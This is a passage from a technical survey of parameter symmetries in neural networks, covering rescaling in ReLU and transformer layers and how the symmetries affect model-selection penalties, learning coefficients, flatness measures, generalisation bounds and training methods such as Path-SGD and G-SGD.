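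With model width d = 4,096 and 11,008 hidden units, the layer has 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 = 135,266,304 weights. Rescaling removes 11,008 dimensions from the parameter space, or 0.008 percent. This fraction is 1/(3d) for any number of hidden units, so it shrinks as models get wider. If the gate used ReLU instead of SiLU, g would also have a free scale, and rescaling would remove two dimensions per unit.

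### Attention layers

Each head in an attention layer has four d × k matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, where k is the head width. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each token gives to every other token, while the value and output matrices determine what information each token receives.

In each head, the value and output matrices act one after the other with no activation in between, so they form a linear network of width k with d inputs and d outputs. The symmetries of this network reduce the dimension of the parameter space by k² per head. With d = 4,096 and 32 heads of width 128, the reduction is 32 × 128² = 524,288 per attention layer, almost 48 times that for the gated layer.

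The query and key matrices also affect the output only through their product, which removes another k² dimensions per head if the model doesn't encode token positions inside the attention layer. The total removed is then 1,048,576 dimensions, or 1.6 percent of the layer's 67,108,864 weights. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, for typical weights, these matrix symmetries and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of a multi-head attention layer.

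Most recent models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices. It rotates the k coordinates in pairs, by angles that depend on the distance between the two tokens. A matrix and its inverse, placed on either side of this rotation, cancel only if the matrix commutes with the rotation for every distance. Such a matrix can only scale and rotate each pair of coordinates, which is equivalent to multiplying the pair by a nonzero complex number. The symmetry therefore removes k dimensions per head from the parameter space instead of k², which is 128 instead of 16,384 in the example.

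Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that for typical weights there are no further symmetries with rotary encoding either. They also show that the older sinusoidal encoding, which adds a fixed vector to each token before the attention layer, leaves the symmetries unchanged. They conclude that rotary attention represents a strictly larger class of functions because its symmetry group is smaller. The rotary class has more dimensions, but it doesn't contain the other class. With rotary encoding, the scores that determine the attention weights depend on distance unless they are all zero, so a rotary head can't reproduce a head with nonzero scores that ignore position.

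In grouped-query attention, the heads in each group share one key matrix and one value matrix, so they must also share their symmetries. Nguyen and Montúfar find one pair of invertible matrices per group. Without rotary encoding, the symmetries of 32 heads in 8 groups reduce the dimension of the parameter space by 262,144, compared with 1,048,576 if each head had its own key and value matrices.

In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) find the same groups for attention with and without rotary encoding. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. The usual model of that size has 12 layers of 12 heads with width 64, which gives 144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 redundant dimensions, or 1.1 percent of the parameters. In GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, transformations from the group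 left the outputs unchanged to machine precision, while transformations outside it caused large errors. Such tests can confirm a symmetry, but ruling out untested symmetries requires the proof.

### Symmetries of the whole transformer

Wang and Wang describe the symmetry group of a complete model as a product of separate groups, one per layer. This leaves out symmetries that must change all the layers together, such as the one in models with RMSNorm. Every block reads from and adds to the same token vector, called the residual stream. Rotating a vector doesn't change its root mean square, so RMSNorm without gains commutes with rotations. *ARO* (2026) explains that one can therefore rotate the stream without changing the model's output, by applying a rotation to every matrix that writes to the stream and the inverse to every matrix that reads from it. The residual connections force all blocks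 to use the same rotation, so this symmetry removes d(d − 1)/2 directions once for the whole model, not once per block.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends this to layer normalisation by rewriting it as RMSNorm and absorbing the gains and mean subtraction into neighbouring linear layers.

Rotations of the stream still lower the dimension by d(d − 1)/2 when the normalisation layers have gains, because the neighbouring weights can absorb the gains. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of gains and W the weight matrix applied after it, with tokens as row vectors. After a rotation R of the stream, replacing W with Γ⁻¹RᵀΓW restores the function, because RΓ·Γ⁻¹RᵀΓW = ΓW. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates remain if one normalisation layer has gains that are all different,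 but this result assumes that the gains stay separate from the weights.

The exception is a model that uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into predictions. Correcting the matrix for one use also changes it for the other, so the model loses the continuous rotation symmetry if the final gains are all different.

The original Llama 7B, for example, has 6,738,415,616 parameters. It has the dimensions used above, 32 blocks, rotary encoding, RMSNorm, and separate input and output matrices for 32,000 tokens.

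| Symmetry | Directions removed |
|---|---|
| Value and output matrices | 16,777,216 |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 8,386,560 |
| Rescaling in the gated layers | 352,256 |
| Gains of the 65 normalisation layers | 266,240 |
| Query and key matrices | 131,072 |
| Total | 25,913,344 |

That is 0.38 percent of the parameters, and rescaling hidden units accounts for only 0.005 percent. Multiplying the whole residual stream by a constant would add one more direction, but this symmetry is only approximate because RMSNorm in practice adds a small constant before dividing. The directions in the table are independent at typical settings. Any unlisted symmetry would lower the dimension further, so the total is a lower bound on the number of dimensions lost.

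The next table gives the general counts, where d is the model width and k is the head width. Each count holds at typical settings and covers only the symmetry named in its row.

| Architecture | Symmetry | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | one positive factor per hidden neuron | H |
| Monomial xʳ, r at least 2 | factor c on incoming weights, 1/cʳ on outgoing | H |
| Tanh or GELU | no continuous rescaling | 0 |
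| Linear, hidden width r, no biases | invertible r × r matrix | r² |
| Radial activation, hidden width r | rotation of the hidden layer | r(r − 1)/2 |
| Convolutional with ReLU | one positive factor per feature map | number of feature maps |
| Residual with ReLU | shared factors on the main path, separate ones inside blocks | main-path width + neurons inside blocks |
| Batch normalisation with gain, shift and ReLU | free incoming scale; gain and shift against outgoing weights | 2 per neuron, 3 with a bias |
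| RMSNorm gains | each gain against the next matrix | d per normalisation layer |
| Gated feedforward (SwiGLU) | linear branch against output matrix | 1 per hidden unit |
| Attention without rotary encoding | two invertible k × k matrices per head | 2k² per head |
| Attention with rotary encoding | one invertible k × k matrix and k/2 complex factors per head | k² + k per head |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, separate input and output matrices | one rotation for the whole model | d(d − 1)/2 |

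## Parameter counts in model selection, generalisation bounds and flatness

Statisticians count parameters because a model with more of them can fit more of the noise in its data. To compare models fairly, they add a charge for parameters to each model's loss. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, sets this charge at

(D/2)·log n

for D parameters and n data points, with the natural logarithm. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The model with the smallest sum wins. For the 784–100–10 network and 60,000 training images, the charge is about 437,400. Since the network has only D − H degrees of freedom after rescaling, it isn't obvious that D is the right number to put in the formula.

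### Where the charge comes from

The BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all parameter settings. The average uses a prior φ(θ), a probability density that one chooses before seeing the data. If L(θ) is the average loss per data point, the marginal likelihood is

∫ e^(−nL(θ))·φ(θ) dθ.

For large n, only settings near the minimum of L contribute much. The loss is roughly quadratic there, and a direction with curvature a contributes

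∫ e^(−nat²/2) dt = √(2π/(na)).

Each direction therefore contributes a factor of n^(−1/2), so all D directions together contribute n^(−D/2), whose negative logarithm is (D/2)·log n. The result also depends on the curvatures and the prior density at the minimum, but the BIC drops them because they don't depend on n.

If a = 0, the formula divides by zero. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) therefore lists a Fisher matrix with no zero eigenvalues among the conditions for using the BIC. A ReLU network fails this condition at almost every parameter setting, because rescaling alone gives the matrix H zero eigenvalues.

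### Integrating over the scales

The remedy is to integrate over the scales separately. Let s stand for the H scales and r for the other D − H coordinates, and let J(s, r) be the factor by which the change of coordinates multiplies volumes. The loss depends only on r, so the marginal likelihood is

∫ e^(−nL(r)) · [ ∫ φ(s, r)·J(s, r) ds ] dr.

The inner integral doesn't contain n. It is the prior density of the reduced setting r, which we can write as φ̄(r). What remains is an ordinary integral over D − H dimensions. If the Hessian with respect to r has no zero eigenvalues at the minimum, and φ̄ is continuous, positive and finite there, the same argument as before gives a charge of

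((D − H)/2)·log n.

For the 784–100–10 network this is about 436,800, or 550 less than before. Reordering the hidden neurons gives 100! copies of the minimum, which raises the log marginal likelihood by log(100!) ≈ 364 if the prior treats the neurons alike. This amount is the same for every n, so it doesn't count towards the dimension.

The prior matters because orbits are infinitely long. In the network v·ReLU(wx) with w > 0, take s = w as the scale and the slope p = wv as the remaining coordinate. Then

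φ̄(p) = ∫ φ(s, p/s) ds/s, over all s > 0.

If φ is constant, this integral is infinite for every p, so a flat prior over all weights makes the marginal likelihood infinite whatever the data. With independent standard normal priors on w and v, φ̄ is about 0.067 at slope 1 and 0.0018 at slope 4. Their negative natural logarithms are 2.7 and 6.3, so this prior favours the smaller slope by 3.6 on this scale, regardless of the number of data points.

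Restricting the weights to a bounded region also works. Aoyagi (2025) does this in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* and proves that the coefficient of log n doesn't depend on the prior if the prior is positive at the optimum. Near the optimum, such a prior lies between two positive constants, and replacing it with either constant changes the integral by at most a fixed factor.

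The normal prior causes a milder problem at slope zero, where φ̄ is infinite but grows only like −log|p| as p approaches zero. Since n data points determine the slope to within about 1/√n, the average of φ̄ over that range is proportional to log n. The penalty is then ½·log n − log log n, slightly below the usual ½·log n. Slope zero corresponds to the zero function, whose fibre contains pieces of both axes of the (w, v) plane that meet at the origin.

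### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models like this, replaces D/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines λ as the exponent for which V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, where V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. When the loss is quadratic in all D directions, each coordinate has to be within about √ε of its best value, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(D/2) and λ = D/2. If H directions have no effect and the rest are quadratic, λ = (D − H)/2.

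In general, minus the log marginal likelihood is

n·L + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded remainder,

where L is the smallest average loss and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. In the slope example m is 2 at slope zero and 1 elsewhere. Smooth changes of coordinates don't affect λ. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives this rule for analytic changes of coordinates, with the volume factor absorbed into the prior, just as J was above.

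The coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian model predicts. Nagayasu and Watanabe explain that the expected prediction error, beyond the noise in the data, is how much one more data point increases the expected value of this expression, minus the entropy of the noise. Since log(n + 1) − log n is about 1/n, the error is about λ/n.

Removing the scales gives the right λ only where the reduced space is regular. Two small ReLU networks without biases show how this can fail elsewhere. Both have two inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution and use squared error as the loss.

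The first network is v·ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with three parameters and one hidden neuron, so (D − H)/2 = 1. If the true function is zero, the expected squared error is ½v²(w₁² + w₂²). For typical incoming weights, this is at most of order ε when v is within about √ε of zero, so V(ε) is proportional to √ε and λ is 1/2. After the rescaling symmetry is removed, the neuron has two coordinates, a signed size and a direction. A nonzero function determines both, but the zero function determines only the size and leaves the direction free.

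The second network has two hidden neurons, but the true function is ReLU(x₁), which needs only one. Absorb the outgoing weights, taken as positive, into the incoming ones, so that the network becomes ReLU(u₁·x) + ReLU(u₂·x). One of the settings that fit is u₁ = u₂ = (½, 0). The four reduced coordinates then behave as follows:

- moving some of the slope from one neuron to the other has no effect;
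- the two entries of u₁ + u₂ change the function to first order, so each must be within about √ε of its correct value;
- tilting u₁ and u₂ in opposite directions by an angle t changes the function only in thin wedges between the two bends, because elsewhere the changes cancel.

The width of the wedges and the error inside them are both proportional to t, so the expected squared error is proportional to t²·t = t³, and t has to be within about ε^(1/3) of zero. Multiplying the three ranges gives V(ε) ∝ ε^(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3), so λ = 4/3. Other settings that compute ReLU(x₁), such as those where the second neuron has outgoing weight zero, don't give a smaller λ.

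| Hidden neurons | True function | (D − H)/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | ReLU(x₁) | 2 | 4/3 |

The functional dimension also gives the wrong answer for the last row. At any fixed input off the bend, a small enough tilt has no effect, so the tilt adds nothing to the Jacobian's rank. The functional dimension is therefore two, and half of that is 1. The correct value is larger because the tilt counts as a fraction of a dimension.

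Aoyagi gives a formula for all ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It divides the hidden neurons into groups, treats each group as a linear network on the inputs where the group is active, and adds the coefficients of these linear networks. For the zero function, this gives the correct value of 1/2. For the two neurons that share a bend, the linear formula gives 1 instead of 4/3, because a linear network has no wedges.

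Nagayasu and Watanabe give an upper bound on λ for deep networks. Ordinary singular learning theory requires a loss that is analytic in the parameters, which ReLU doesn't guarantee, so they estimate the volume directly. Suppose a 784–10–10 ReLU network plus noise produced the data, and the fitted network is 784–100–10. If the 90 surplus neurons have negative incoming weights and biases, they are off for every image, since pixel values aren't negative. Those weights and biases can take any negative values, and the neurons' outgoing weights can take any values. Only the 7,960 parameters of the smaller network have to be within about 1/√n of their correct values, so λ is at most half that number, 3,980. Surplus layers don't raise the bound either, because a layer whose neurons are always on can pass its input along.

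Rescaling lowers this bound slightly, to 3,975. Each of the ten neurons that contribute to the output can take any scale, which frees ten of the 7,960 parameters. For the full 784–100–10 network, (D − H)/2 is 39,705, so accounting for the surplus neurons lowers the bound far more than rescaling does.

### How rescaling changes sharpness

Another way to judge a trained network is by the shape of the loss around it. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly nearby and sharp if it rises steeply. Researchers have suspected since the 1990s that flat minima generalise better. One argument is that small errors in the weights barely raise the loss at a flat minimum, so the weights can be described in fewer bits. Two common measures of sharpness are the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues.

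Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling a ReLU network can change these measures without changing its function. Take 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1) again, with the single training input (1, 1), and let the correct answer be 16, so that the network fits it exactly. With the loss ½(f − 16)², the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, the squared length of the output's gradient. The gradient is (2, 2, 2, 8), so the eigenvalue is 76. Rescaling by c turns it into

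12/c² + 64c².

At c = 1/5 this is 302.6. It has no upper limit, and its smallest value is 55.4, at c ≈ 0.66. Rescaling can therefore make this minimum look arbitrarily sharp, but not much flatter than it was.

Dinh and colleagues prove that for networks with one hidden layer, every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent settings whose largest eigenvalue exceeds any given number. In deeper networks, rescaling whole layers can make many eigenvalues large at once. Two other measures fail as well:

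- **Volume.** One can measure the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays below some threshold. This region has infinite volume at every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, so all of these minima come out equally flat.
- **Largest nearby loss.** One can look for the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Shrinking the incoming weights until their length equals that distance brings a constant function within reach, and its loss is usually high.

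They did not find a similar counterexample for a version that searches for the highest loss only in a random subspace.

Defining flatness on the reduced space removes the dependence on rescaling. Miyagawa measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian on this space. For a network that fits every training example under squared error, the trace equals the average squared length of the output's gradient on the reduced space, which depends on how length is defined. In the example, fixing the first incoming weight at 1 gives 6·ReLU(x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + 1/3), and with Euclidean length in the three remaining coordinates, the trace is 36 + 36 + 7.1 = 79.1. Fixing the outgoing weight at 1 instead gives ReLU(6x₁ + 8x₂ + 2), and the trace is 3. Rescaling the original weights changes neither number, but the symmetry gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

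Dinh and colleagues had anticipated this, pointing out that any invertible change of coordinates alters the Hessian, even one unrelated to rescaling.

Dong and Cheng avoid the arbitrary choice by defining lengths from the training outputs. But when a network fits the data exactly under squared error, its Hessian equals the matrix that defines these lengths. Every direction in the reduced space then has curvature one, so the trace is D − H for every regular setting that fits exactly. Flatness measured this way can't distinguish a network that generalises from one that has only memorised the training set.

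Miyagawa's measure does lead to a bound on the test error. The proof assumes that most test inputs lie close to a training input and that the network is linear near each training input. A small value of the measure then limits how much the output varies between a training input and the test inputs around it. Miyagawa trained networks with 4 inputs and 6 to 40 hidden neurons on 25 examples. Of 32 runs, 28 fitted the data, and all 28 had test errors well below the bound. However, Miyagawa drew the test inputs from small balls around the training inputs, so the main assumption held by construction. The experiments therefore don't show how informative the bound would be on ordinary data. Miyagawa leaves deep networks for later work.

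Even a perfect measure of flatness might not predict generalisation. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies two-layer ReLU networks for which flatness provably implies generalisation, and others for which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. For some of the networks in the second group, algorithms that seek flat minima still find solutions that generalise well, so flatness alone can't explain their success. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that minima found with large datasets tend to look sharp on smaller datasets, and that none of the flat minima in its high-dimensional experiments performed as well as these sharp minima.

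### Generalisation bounds that allow for rescaling

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the test error of a network whose weights are random. Typically one takes the trained weights and adds Gaussian noise. Call the resulting distribution Q, and let P be a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data. For any fixed t > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

average test error ≤ average training error + t/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/t.

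The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* prints t² instead of t, apparently by mistake.) With the best t, the last two terms sum to √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(2n)). A bound of 1 or more is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

Rescaling all the networks drawn from Q leaves their errors unchanged, but it can make the divergence smaller or arbitrarily large. Because the bound holds for every Q at once, one can choose the rescaling with the smallest divergence after training. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* proves that, for a Gaussian prior centred at zero, exactly one choice of factors achieves this minimum. Adjusting the factors one neuron at a time converges to that choice, much as repeated balancing converges to the smallest sum of squared weights.

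The experiments used fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images, with a mean test accuracy of 97.5 percent. For these networks, the prior had a standard deviation of 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03. The experiments also used a convolutional network with about 5.2 million parameters, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, for which the standard deviations varied. Rescaling typically made the divergence about four times smaller and roughly halved the bounds, as expected from the square root in the bounds, and it made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

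So few factors can have a large effect because each one changes the noise on many weights. Each weight adds about 3 to the divergence even if its trained value is zero, because the noise is much narrower than the prior. Suppose a hidden neuron has 785 incoming parameters and 10 outgoing weights, and the squares in each group add up to 1.5. Its share of the divergence is about 2,392. Multiplying the incoming parameters by 19 also widens their noise by a factor of 19, which brings it much closer to the prior. The outgoing weights are divided by 19, which narrows their noise and increases their contribution, but there are only ten of them, so the neuron's share still falls to about 506.

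For a 784–100–10 network made of such neurons, the square-root term falls from about 1.47 to 0.68. The improvement comes from fitting Q to the prior, with one factor adjusting the noise on 795 weights, and has little to do with having D − H degrees of freedom instead of D. A bound of 0.68 is still far above an error rate of 2.5 percent.

Comparing the distributions of the path products and weight signs, instead of the weights, gives better bounds in principle. The resulting divergence is never larger than the divergence between the weight distributions, even after the best rescaling. But a product of Gaussian weights isn't Gaussian, and products along paths that share a weight aren't independent, so nobody knows how to compute this divergence except in tiny networks.

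### If D − H is almost D

The reduced count can't explain why large networks generalise, because it is nearly as large as the original one. A model that gives every digit a probability of one tenth has no parameters, and its total loss on 60,000 images is 60,000·log 10 ≈ 138,200. With the reduced count, the BIC penalty for the 784–100–10 network is about 436,800. The uniform model therefore scores better than the network even if the network's loss is zero, yet similar networks classify about 97 percent of test images correctly. The BIC assumes many more data points than parameters, and here there are fewer. The reduced count is also close to the original for large transformers, since their known symmetries remove at most about one percent of the parameters.

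One reply is that the relevant number is λ rather than (D − H)/2. If a 784–10–10 network had produced the labels, the bound of 3,975 on λ would give a penalty of about 43,700, well below the loss from guessing. This argument needs a small network that fits the data almost perfectly. Nagayasu and Watanabe allow for a small mismatch, but the mismatch must shrink faster than 1/n, and nobody has shown that real images meet this condition.

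Another reply, from Bushnaq and colleagues, is to stop taking ε to zero. With finite data, loss differences below some level are indistinguishable from noise, so directions that barely change the loss shouldn't count in full. They define the effective parameter count at level ε as twice the derivative of log V(ε) with respect to log ε. They also replace the training loss with a measure of how much the outputs differ from the trained network's, so that different functions with equal loss don't count as the same.

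Their example has one parameter and the loss c²w² + w⁴, with c small. When ε is large, the fourth power dominates, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the effective count is 1/2. When ε is very small, the quadratic term dominates and the count rises to 1. The two terms are equal at w = c, where both equal c⁴, so the change happens around ε = c⁴ (0.0001 for c = 0.1), not at c^(1/4) as they state. Kühn and Rosenow found many near-zero eigenvalues in trained ReLU networks. This definition discounts the corresponding directions, which D − H counts in full. How to choose ε is an open problem.

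Checking either reply on a large network requires estimating λ by sampling, since exact values are available only for special cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for losses that are polynomials in two parameters, and the number of steps grows as the square of the degree. Its results can be used to calibrate the sampling methods. Researchers have estimated λ for selected groups of transformer weights while holding the others fixed, but they had no exact values for comparison.

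## Training in weights and training in reduced coordinates

Gradient descent moves equivalent networks differently, because rescaling a neuron by c divides the derivatives for its incoming weights and bias by c and multiplies those for its outgoing weights by c. Each step therefore scales in the opposite way to the weight it changes, but it would have to scale in the same way for the two networks to stay equivalent.

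Smaller steps don't remove the difference. Take 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1) again, with the single training input (1, 1) and the correct answer 10. In the limit of infinitely small steps, training from the weights (3, 4, 1, 2) and from the equivalent (0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 10) ends at

ReLU(3.77x₁ + 5.10x₂ + 1.13) and ReLU(4.00x₁ + 5.99x₂ + 0.01).

Both functions equal 10 at (1, 1), but at (0, 0) the first equals 1.13 and the second equals 0.01. From the first starting point, most of the change comes from the outgoing weight, and this shrinks all three coefficients roughly in proportion. From the second starting point, nearly all of the change comes from the incoming parameters, and this lowers each coefficient by about 2.

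The same problem affects methods that use gradients to decide which parts of a trained network matter. In transformer attention, multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c doesn't change the model's function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that such factors can put the heads in any order of gradient size, provided the gradients aren't zero. One test removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each of two equivalent versions of a film-review classifier. The two sets of removed heads differed in four heads, and the pruned models reached 94.84 and 50.92 percent accuracy, the second about the same as guessing.

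### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move with velocity −∇L. For each hidden neuron i, let

hᵢ = (sum of squares of its incoming weights and bias) − (sum of squares of its outgoing weights).

The gradient of hᵢ is 2uᵢ, twice the rescaling direction, and the gradient of the loss is orthogonal to uᵢ. Therefore

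dhᵢ/dt = −2uᵢ·∇L = 0,

so hᵢ keeps its initial value throughout training. In the example, h is 26 − 4 = 22 at the first start and 1.04 − 100 = −98.96 at the second.

Real training takes finite steps, and Peyré (2026), in *Mean field conservation laws*, notes that these generally introduce an error. For one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the error is easy to compute. The terms proportional to η cancel, and hᵢ changes by

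η²·(‖gradient for incoming parameters‖² − ‖gradient for outgoing weights‖²).

With η = 0.01, the first step from (3, 4, 1, 2) changes h from 22 to 21.81. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps roughly halves the total drift in h. Random batches don't add a larger error, because the orthogonality holds for the loss on any batch.

Weight decay makes a bigger difference. It pulls each parameter towards zero in proportion to its size. With strength μ, this gives dhᵢ/dt = −2μhᵢ, so every hᵢ decays to zero, where the incoming length (including the bias) equals the outgoing length.

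Momentum, which mixes each gradient with earlier ones, also breaks the conservation. Each gradient is orthogonal to the rescaling direction at the point where it was computed, but that direction has changed by the time momentum reuses the gradient. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) shows that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases have no conserved function when trained with momentum, and calculations on a sample of small deeper networks found none either.

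There are H conserved quantities and H directions that rescaling removes, and for a single neuron it is easy to see how they fit together. If its incoming length is A and its outgoing length is B, rescaling by c turns h into

c²A² − B²/c².

This expression increases with c and takes every real value exactly once. The orbit and the value of h therefore determine the weights. Gradient flow changes the orbit but not h, so the scale can't change independently of the orbit, and the initial scale influences training throughout.

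### When the reduced coordinates are enough

For the network v·ReLU(wx), with w positive and positive training inputs, only the slope p = wv matters. Let F(p) be the loss as a function of the slope. Under gradient flow,

dp/dt = −(w² + v²)·F′(p).

Peyré (2026), in *Intrinsic dynamics of overparameterized dynamics*, compares the factors (1, 1) and (2, 1/2). Their product is 1 in both cases, but w² + v² is 2 for the first pair and 17/4 for the second, so the second product changes more than twice as fast. Since (w² + v²)² = (w² − v²)² + 4w²v², one can write the equation as

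dp/dt = −√(h² + 4p²)·F′(p).

The equation for the slope no longer contains the weights, but it still contains the constant h, so each starting value of h gives a different equation.

For larger networks, let Φ be the vector of path products and F the loss as a function of Φ. As long as no neuron switches at a training input, the chain rule gives

dΦ/dt = −M·∇F(Φ), where M = (∂Φ/∂θ)·(∂Φ/∂θ)ᵀ.

The matrix M depends on the weights, so this isn't yet an equation in Φ alone. Marcotte and colleagues study when Φ and the starting point determine M throughout training, for every smooth loss F. They work out a linear example that also describes a single ReLU neuron while it is on. For v·ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), with p = (vw₁, vw₂, vb),

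M = v²·I + ppᵀ/v², where v² = (√(h² + 4‖p‖²) − h)/2.

At p = (6, 8, 2) and h = 22, the square root is 30 and v² is 4, as it should be.

They prove that Φ and the conserved quantities determine M near every setting with no zero parameters, for ReLU networks on any directed graph without cycles. Because the path map has rank D − H, any direction that leaves Φ unchanged to first order is a combination of the rescaling directions u₁, …, u_H. A direction that leaves every hᵢ unchanged to first order is orthogonal to every uᵢ. Only the zero vector satisfies both conditions, so Φ and the hᵢ together determine the weights locally, and hence M.

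The rank also shows that the list of conserved quantities is complete. The gradient of any quantity that stays constant for every F must be orthogonal to the gradients of all the path products, which leaves only combinations of the uᵢ. So at most H conserved quantities can be independent. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), by the same three researchers, proved this for one hidden layer and checked it by computer for deeper networks. Their later proof covers layered networks with at least two neurons per layer and at most one parameter equal to zero.

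Even when the equation exists, it can be awkward to write down. For a network with two hidden layers, one input, one output and no biases, Marcotte and colleagues give a formula containing the squares of the first and last layers' weights. Finding these squares from Φ and the hᵢ requires solving a system of coupled quadratic equations.

Linear networks can have fewer conserved quantities than symmetry directions. With r hidden neurons and no biases, the symmetries typically remove r² directions, but the conserved quantities form a symmetric r × r matrix with only r(r + 1)/2 independent entries. For r = 2, there are three conserved quantities and four symmetry directions. Moving along the leftover direction changes neither the matrix product nor the conserved values, but it usually changes M. If the conserved matrix is a multiple of the identity, the leftover directions only rotate the hidden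 neurons into each other. This doesn't affect M, so the product has its own equation in that case.

Marcotte and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary when the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output, both weight matrices have full rank, and the equation must also hold for losses with kinks. For a hidden layer wider than both, Tao (2026) shows in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* that, unless the network has one input and one output, a random start has probability zero of giving an equation for the product that works for every smooth loss. The equation may still hold approximately, or for one particular loss.

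### Path-SGD and G-SGD

Researchers have also tried to remove the influence of the scales from training. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, modify stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent on random batches. They measure the size of a step by how much it changes the path products. Finding the best step under this measure is too hard, so they treat each weight as if all the others were fixed. In the version they tested, the update is

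θₖ ← θₖ − (η/γₖ)·∂L/∂θₖ,

where γₖ adds up, over all paths through parameter k, the product of the squares of the other parameters on the path.

If a neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by c, γₖ for those weights is divided by c² and the derivative is divided by c, so the step is multiplied by c, as required. (The printed proof wrongly leaves the derivative unchanged, but the theorem is correct.) In the one-neuron network at (3, 4, 1, 2), γₖ is 4 for the incoming parameters and 26 for the outgoing weight. At (0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 10), these values are 100 and 1.04. One step with η = 0.1 from either point lowers the output at input (1, 1) from 16 to 12.9. Computing all the γₖ takes about as much work as adding one example to the batch.

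Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On each dataset they trained from an ordinary random start and from an unbalanced version of it, made by picking a hidden neuron at random 2,000 times and rescaling it by ten times a random factor. SGD and AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, did much worse from the unbalanced start, and in many cases their errors were too high to fit on the plots. Path-SGD followed the same curve from both starts. It often learned faster than the other two from the ordinary start, and sometimes ended with a considerably lower test error, although SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100.

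In *G-SGD* (2018), Meng and colleagues argue that Path-SGD ignores the dependence between path products. Their method instead takes gradient steps in the D − H basis path products. It converts derivatives with respect to the weights into derivatives with respect to these products, which takes little computation because each weight outside the skeleton lies on only one basis path.

They tested it on two 34-layer convolutional networks, a plain one and a ResNet, which has residual connections. The table gives the test errors in percent, averaged over five runs.

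| Network | Dataset | SGD | G-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 7.76 | 7.00 |
| Plain, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 36.41 | 30.74 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 7.13 | 6.66 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 28.60 | 27.74 |

Meng and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on ResNet-34 to its residual connections, which restrict rescaling. They applied G-SGD only inside each residual block. When they gave each method its own form of regularisation, the gap was still 0.38 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100.

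The comparison isn't quite even. Both methods started with a learning rate of 1.0, but a change in a path product isn't comparable to a change of the same size in a weight, so this rate may have suited G-SGD better. The networks also used batch normalisation, for which the conversion of the derivatives is only approximate.

### Path-conditioned training

*Path-conditioned training* (2026) changes only the initial weights and leaves SGD unchanged. If the matrix M were the identity, gradient flow in the weights would act as gradient flow in the path products. The method, PathCond, therefore rescales the initial weights to bring M as close as possible to a multiple of the identity.

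M has a row for every path, so it is far too large to compute. Its nonzero eigenvalues, however, are the same as those of the D × D matrix

G = (∂Φ/∂θ)ᵀ·(∂Φ/∂θ),

whose diagonal entries Gₖₖ are the γₖ of Path-SGD. Let dₖ be the factor by which a rescaling multiplies parameter k. PathCond minimises

D·log(Σₖ Gₖₖ/dₖ²) + Σₖ log dₖ².

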